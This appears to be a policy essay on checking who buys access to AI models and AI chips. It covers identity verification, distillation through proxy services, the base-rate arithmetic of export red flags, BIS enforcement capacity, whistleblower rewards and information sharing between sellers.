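A record linking a person's name to their chat history is more sensitive than a scan of their passport. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that some people use AI as a therapist or close friend. Those people don't need help with cyberattacks or pathogens, so a provider can protect most of their privacy by checking identity only for risky capabilities and suspicious accounts.

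A provider can identify account holders through monitoring, without seeing an identity document. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports the objection that Anthropic's attribution methods seem to let it identify its users fairly easily. If Anthropic can use metadata to link an account to a researcher at DeepSeek, it can presumably do the same to a journalist or dissident. A provider should therefore restrict who can link accounts to people, require a reason and record each search.

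Some customers have agreements that the provider won't store their conversations, which helps protect confidentiality. Anthropic found that state-linked users had abused such agreements to avoid detection, and it considers keeping at least some data necessary for safe access to advanced biology capabilities. A hospital might reasonably want none of its data kept, so the provider could offer it an ordinary model without storage and require storage only for the restricted capabilities.

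Identity checks also exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, but not expired, temporary paper or purely digital ones, and the customer needs a phone with a camera. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Many of them may not be trying to use advanced AI models, but refugees and people waiting for a replacement passport may also lack an accepted document. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form, which can help with a blurry photo but not a missing document. A university or employer could vouch for these users after meeting them, if someone checks the university or employer first.

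### Resale through intermediaries

All of these checks concern the account holder, who may not be the person sending the requests. According to Anthropic, one proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' unrelated requests. Distillers also used third-party cloud platforms that sell access to Claude, so no single company saw all of their traffic.

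Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One request came from someone who Anthropic believes was affiliated with China's military and who wanted to analyze surveillance footage of a particular person. That user thought they were using a Chinese model. A passport check on the account that sent the request to Anthropic would have identified, at best, someone working for the proxy service.

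Some intermediaries are honest. For example, a company that builds a coding assistant on Claude also sends Anthropic requests from people who have no Claude account. The provider can require such companies to check their own customers, but the provider then relies on their records, much as a chip supplier relies on a data center's. The provider can test those checks by trying to buy access through the intermediary under a false identity.

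Like data-center operators, providers could also pool their records to catch a proxy service that spreads its accounts across several companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, according to Music Business Worldwide, which cites Bloomberg. But Anthropic thinks US antitrust rules make sharing harder and has asked Congress to help. Providers could exchange coded versions of card and document numbers, which would reveal matches without giving competitors a readable customer list. They would also need a way to correct mistakes, because someone falsely accused by one provider could otherwise lose access to all three.

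Better account checks would not stop a developer from buying conversations that someone else has already collected. Anthropic says that proxy services often save their users' conversations with American models without permission, and that these services and other resellers sell the conversations to AI developers. The buyer never opens an account with the model provider, so the provider cannot check the buyer's identity.

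## Deciding what the checks prove and what to do next

Any of these checks can pass a customer who is lying or flag one who is honest, so before refusing an order, a seller needs to know how likely a flagged declaration is to be false.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose a seller receives 1,000 orders, 50 of them with false declarations, and reviews every buyer's history, ownership and funding. The review flags 80% of the false orders and 10% of the honest ones. These rates are made up because nobody has published real ones.

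50 × 0.80 = 40 false orders flagged

950 × 0.10 = 95 honest orders flagged

Only 40 of the 135 flagged orders, or 30%, are false. If the seller refused them all, it would turn away more than two honest customers for every smuggler.

So it calls the end user named in each flagged order. Assume the calls have the same error rates as the review and that their mistakes are unrelated to the review's. The calls flag 32 of the 40 false orders but only about 10 of the 95 honest ones, which leaves about 42 orders, 32 of them false.

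The drawback is that the seller now misses 18 false orders, 10 that passed the review and eight that it cleared after the call. A stricter seller could call the end user about every order and hold any that either check flags.

| Procedure | Orders held | False orders held | Honest orders held | False orders that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 135 | 40 (30%) | 95 | 10 |
| **Review, then call about flagged orders** | 42 | 32 (77%) | 10 | 18 |
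| Review and call for every order, hold if either flags | 229 | 48 (21%) | 181 | 2 |

The strict version makes sense for a $170 million order, where one mistake could put thousands of chips in the wrong hands, but it would be excessive for two servers going to a university.

As with copied records, the second check is useful only if it draws on different evidence. Rereading the customers' documents would leave all 135 orders flagged, and asking the customers for new documents can be worse. Suppose 90% of flagged customers, honest or not, can produce a convincing letter. The seller then clears 36 of the 40 false orders and about 85 of the 95 honest ones. Of the 14 or so orders still flagged, 30% are false, the same share as before. But 46 of the 50 false orders have now gone through, including the 10 that the first check missed.

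The results also depend on how common false orders are:

| False orders per 1,000 | Share of flagged orders that are false, after the review | After the review and the call |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 39% |
| 50 | 30% | 77% |
| 200 | 67% | 94% |

If only 1% of orders are false, most customers that fail both checks are still honest. A seller can roughly estimate its own rate of false orders by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the orders it would otherwise approve. In the example, 865 orders passed the review, including 10 false ones, so investigating a tenth of them would find one false order on average.

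### Five possible decisions

The call cleared about 94 of the flagged orders, but eight of these (about 9%) are false, compared with 1% of the orders that passed the review. The seller can ship the cleared orders, but it should attach conditions.

| Decision | When it fits | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | No red flags, and outside evidence supports the end user, site and use | Ships the order |
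| Approve with conditions | Outside evidence has resolved every flag, but the customer is new or the order is large | Ships in stages, with inspection rights, a resale ban and a deadline for each chip's first location reply |
| Hold | A flag is unresolved, but evidence could still settle it | Ships nothing, tells the customer what evidence it needs and sets a deadline |
| Refuse | Evidence contradicts the declaration, or the deadline passes | Cancels the order and alerts all its sales offices to the names and addresses involved |
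| Report | There are signs of attempted or completed diversion | Gives BIS the file and does not warn the customer |

Conditions can't replace an answer to a red flag, however many inspections the buyer offers to accept.

A seller will often need to report an order as well as refuse it, since a smuggler it turns away can try another seller. US export rules generally don't require a seller to report a suspicious order it has declined. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require chip manufacturers to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The June draft made reporting failed location checks optional.

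### What resolves a red flag

To resolve a flag, the seller needs outside evidence that addresses the particular doubt, not another signature from the customer.

| Red flag | Not enough | Could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear end user | Another end-use statement | An employee of the end user, reached independently, who can describe the order |
| Too little power at the site | A growth plan | The electricity company's confirmation of enough power by the delivery date |
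| Payment from an unrelated company | A letter from the buyer | The payer's explanation, supported by a contract and bank records |
| Possible parent in China | A clean search of restricted-party lists | The audited accounts of the company that really owns the buyer |
| Chips that stop replying | Photographs | An inspection with device attestation |

A high total score across the checks isn't enough to approve a customer. Earthmade Computer would probably have passed six of the eight checks on the buyer, but if its stated end users were false, as prosecutors allege, those six results were irrelevant.

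The salesperson who earns a commission on the order shouldn't decide whether a flag is resolved. In the Super Micro case, two defendants allegedly worked to get the compliance team's holds lifted. Nvidia is now looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a committee of its board, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). Another new committee, made up only of independent directors, will oversee trade compliance. These changes should make it harder for sales managers to overrule a refusal, provided the officer can stop a shipment.

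### What to record and when to check again

For every important fact, the file should show who supplied it, how that person knew, and the date. For every flag, it should show the doubt, the evidence that settled it, and who made the decision. The seller should also record failed attempts to confirm something, and any employee's objection. Investigators may find other records anyway. ThinkSet's *AI Infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of an Outlook calendar that shows a meeting with the end users themselves.

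The government currently has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, asked Congress in February 2026 to extend the limit to ten years. A cautious seller would therefore keep its files for at least ten years, including those on orders it refused.

Some events should trigger a new check immediately:

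| Event | What to check again | Where the first sign may appear |
|---|---|---|
| New owner, director or major lender | Ownership, ultimate parent, restricted-party lists | Company register, news reports |
| New site | Power, floor space, chip location | Slow or missing location replies |
| New customer at a data center | The customer's parent and its share of the computing power | Billing and login records |
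| New use | Whether the license or exemption still applies | Changes in power use or network traffic |
| New rule or Entity List addition | All open orders and existing customers | Federal Register |

The contract should require the buyer to report these changes in advance. A buyer with something to hide won't, so the seller also needs its own alerts. Even if nothing changes, the seller should check ownership before each shipment and chip location every day. The affiliates rule is already scheduled to return after January 10, 2027, and the grace period for data centers that already serve restricted customers ends on February 17.

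### Who should do the checking

| | Incentive | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Profit from the sale, limited by the risk of a penalty | Their own customers' orders and payments | Plenty of money, but often few compliance staff |
| BIS | No profit from the sale, but exposed to political pressure | Can demand records in the United States; depends on host governments abroad | 299 enforcement positions in fiscal year 2026 |
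| Independent auditors | Want to be hired again | Whatever sites and files the contract opens to them | Can grow with demand, but BIS has no accreditation system |

Sellers have the most information but a weak legal incentive to look for more. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), the report behind CNAS's smuggling estimate, explains that exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A company can therefore limit its legal risk by doing the minimum.

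BIS doesn't have the staff to do the checking for them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, he set out what the administration wants to change:

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
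| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

If the 25 officials abroad did all of BIS's roughly 1,500 annual end-use checks, each would do about 60 a year. At that rate, 65 officials could do about 3,900. That would be a big improvement, but still far from enough to routinely visit every buyer of controlled goods.

Congress may not provide the money. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for $303 million for the whole agency in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but Mondaq puts the amount enacted at $235 million. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, so it is hard to tell how many people the agency needs.

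Staff numbers overstate capacity if some of the staff are assigned to other work. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reports that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents and that three or four at a time guarded Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited credible threats against him.

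A more serious allegation concerns the government's willingness to act. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four unnamed people who say dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips virtually stopped in 2025. One source put the number at 50 or 60 and said the change followed repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A spokesman for Lutnick called any claim that he interfered "completely false". Commerce's inspector general began an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on November 20, 2026. Whatever the outcome, a system that sends every lead to a single agency can fail if that agency's leaders don't want to pursue them.

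A sensible division would have sellers check every order, accredited auditors visit the sites, and BIS recheck a random sample of both kinds of check. BIS would also keep the work that needs legal powers, such as seizing records. Taxpayers should pay for BIS, and sellers and buyers should pay for the routine checks because they profit from the trade, but they shouldn't choose their own auditors.

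Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports Lutnick's claim that fines would cover the investment in new BIS agents, and Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* quotes him as saying agents bring in three to ten times their cost. BIS's penalties in 2025 were $324 million, about 2.7 times its 2026 enforcement budget. But the median since fiscal year 2011 is only $29 million a year, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on a whistleblower bill. Deterring smugglers is a better reason to hire agents than collecting fines, because an agency that depended on fines would struggle in an ordinary year and be tempted to pursue the companies that could pay most.

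### Do penalties deter careless sellers?

Kessler contrasts the $324 million in 2025 with $16 million in 2024. The trend is less smooth than that comparison suggests, because Seagate, a maker of storage drives, received a single $300 million penalty in 2023, according to ThinkSet. The three recent settlements Kessler names concerned chip-making equipment, chip-design software, and a mix of microelectronics and automotive software. His example involving AI servers is the Super Micro indictment, which hasn't led to a fine.

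BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a seller would make $2 million on a $10 million order and thinks there is a 30% chance that the declaration is false. It also expects BIS to impose the maximum penalty on a quarter of the sellers that ship false orders:

0.30 × 0.25 × $20 million = $1.5 million

The expected penalty is less than the profit, so a seller that cared only about money would ship. If the chance of a false declaration were 77%, as it is after both checks, the expected penalty would be about $3.9 million and the same seller would refuse. But if BIS penalized only 5% of such sellers, the expected penalty would fall to about $0.8 million and the seller would ship. Prison sentences and damage to a company's reputation also deter sellers, but raising the maximum fine won't achieve much if sellers rarely expect to pay it.

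Fines work even less well against a small reseller in Singapore or Malaysia, which may have no American assets and can close before anyone collects. Cutting it off from American goods through the Entity List is a more credible threat, if BIS uses the list. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* found no additions to the list in the Federal Register after October 9, 2025. RedState reports that the next addition, Megaspeed, came on November 23, 2026.

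### Rewards for whistleblowers

An elaborate deception needs many helpers, any of whom could report it. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people to stage the August 2025 audit. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would allow such people to receive 10% to 30% of the fine if they provided original information that led to a penalty of more than $1 million. For the 27-server Earthmade order, the maximum fine would be about $15 million and the reward would be $1.5 million to $4.6 million.

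Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the version the Senate passed in May 2026 bars employers from retaliating and requires credible reports to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. A House committee had approved a companion bill 43–1 in April, according to Bill Sponsor. Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills in the defense bill, but this legislation is not one of them.

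The model is the whistleblower program run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reports that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion in rewards. Since each reward is 10% to 30% of a penalty, the tips contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties, though some of those cases might have succeeded without a tip. Research suggests the program reduced fraud in financial reporting, but Grunewald notes that few studies have examined its effects.

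Employers worry that staff will exaggerate, or take problems straight to the government instead of reporting them internally. The SEC makes whistleblowers swear that their information is true, bans those who file frivolous reports, and rewards people who raise the issue at work first. According to IAPS, three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal year 2021 had tried internal channels first.

BIS faces the harder problems. If it can't collect a fine from a foreign reseller, the whistleblower gets nothing. It already has too many leads, although IAPS expects insiders' reports to be better than most. An alternative is a qui tam lawsuit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. Qui tam cases brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under its main anti-fraud law in 2022. Such lawsuits would also give insiders another route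 if Commerce ignored them. However, a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, and the government supported an appeal.

### Sharing warnings between sellers

A seller's refusal protects only that seller. In the worked example, 18 of the 50 false orders escape, so a smuggler has a 36% chance at each seller that uses this procedure. If three sellers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one ships is:

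1 − 0.64³ ≈ 74%

A warning about a company can stay private for a long time. For 17 months after Nvidia blocked Megaspeed, another seller that searched the Entity List for the company would not have found it.

Sellers could share the names, addresses and serial numbers involved in a refused order, along with the unresolved flag. They shouldn't share prices, quantities or sales plans, because that could help them coordinate against customers. An agreement not to sell to a listed company could also look like an illegal boycott under US antitrust law, so each seller should investigate the warning and decide for itself. The customer needs a way to correct mistakes, as with pooled records of model accounts.

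Confidentiality is a separate obstacle, because customer contracts often forbid disclosure and privacy laws may protect directors' personal details. Sellers can add a clause to new contracts that lets them share information about suspected diversion, but it won't cover existing contracts. A legal safe harbor lets US banks exchange information about suspected money laundering without being sued for it, and Congress could create a similar one for chip sellers.

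BIS could also act as the intermediary, so competitors wouldn't need to see one another's data. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* describes Grunewald and Fist's proposal that companies report foreign transfers of more than 100 controlled items within a month. But if each server counts as one item, the 27-server Earthmade order would not have had to be reported. The threshold should apply to a buyer's total purchases from all sellers over a year.

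### Cost and lost sales

Checking is cheap compared with the value of the chips. If Nvidia employed 360 trade-compliance staff, ten times its reported number, at an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $108 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, even at the late-2024 rate of $35.1 billion a quarter. The cost would be a larger share of revenue for smaller resellers, so manufacturers have a reason to share their tools and findings with them.

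Delay is more expensive. At the $20,000 per chip per year that Gorilla hopes to earn, holding 1,000 chips for a month would cost the buyer about $1.7 million in revenue, roughly 5% of what the chips cost. A phone call to the end user takes much less than a month, but a license application may not. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes BIS's budget request for funding a surge in enforcement without addressing the license backlog. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that government training and outreach have slowed. Industry has a strong argument here, since an honest exporter can't easily follow rules that the government won't explain.

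Verification reduces legitimate sales only when it turns away or discourages honest customers. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, but losing that business would be a cost of banning the sales, not of checking who the buyers are. If each order in the worked example is worth $10 million, refusing every customer the review flags would lose $950 million of honest business. Calling the end users first would cut that loss to about $95 million, and the 135 calls would cost $1.35 million even at $10,000 each.

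Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' likely profits from just three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget. Their median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Smuggling on that scale easily justifies delaying a flagged order by a few days.

A careful seller can still lose business to a competitor that ships the same order without calling anyone. BIS could prevent this by requiring every seller to call the end user for every large order.
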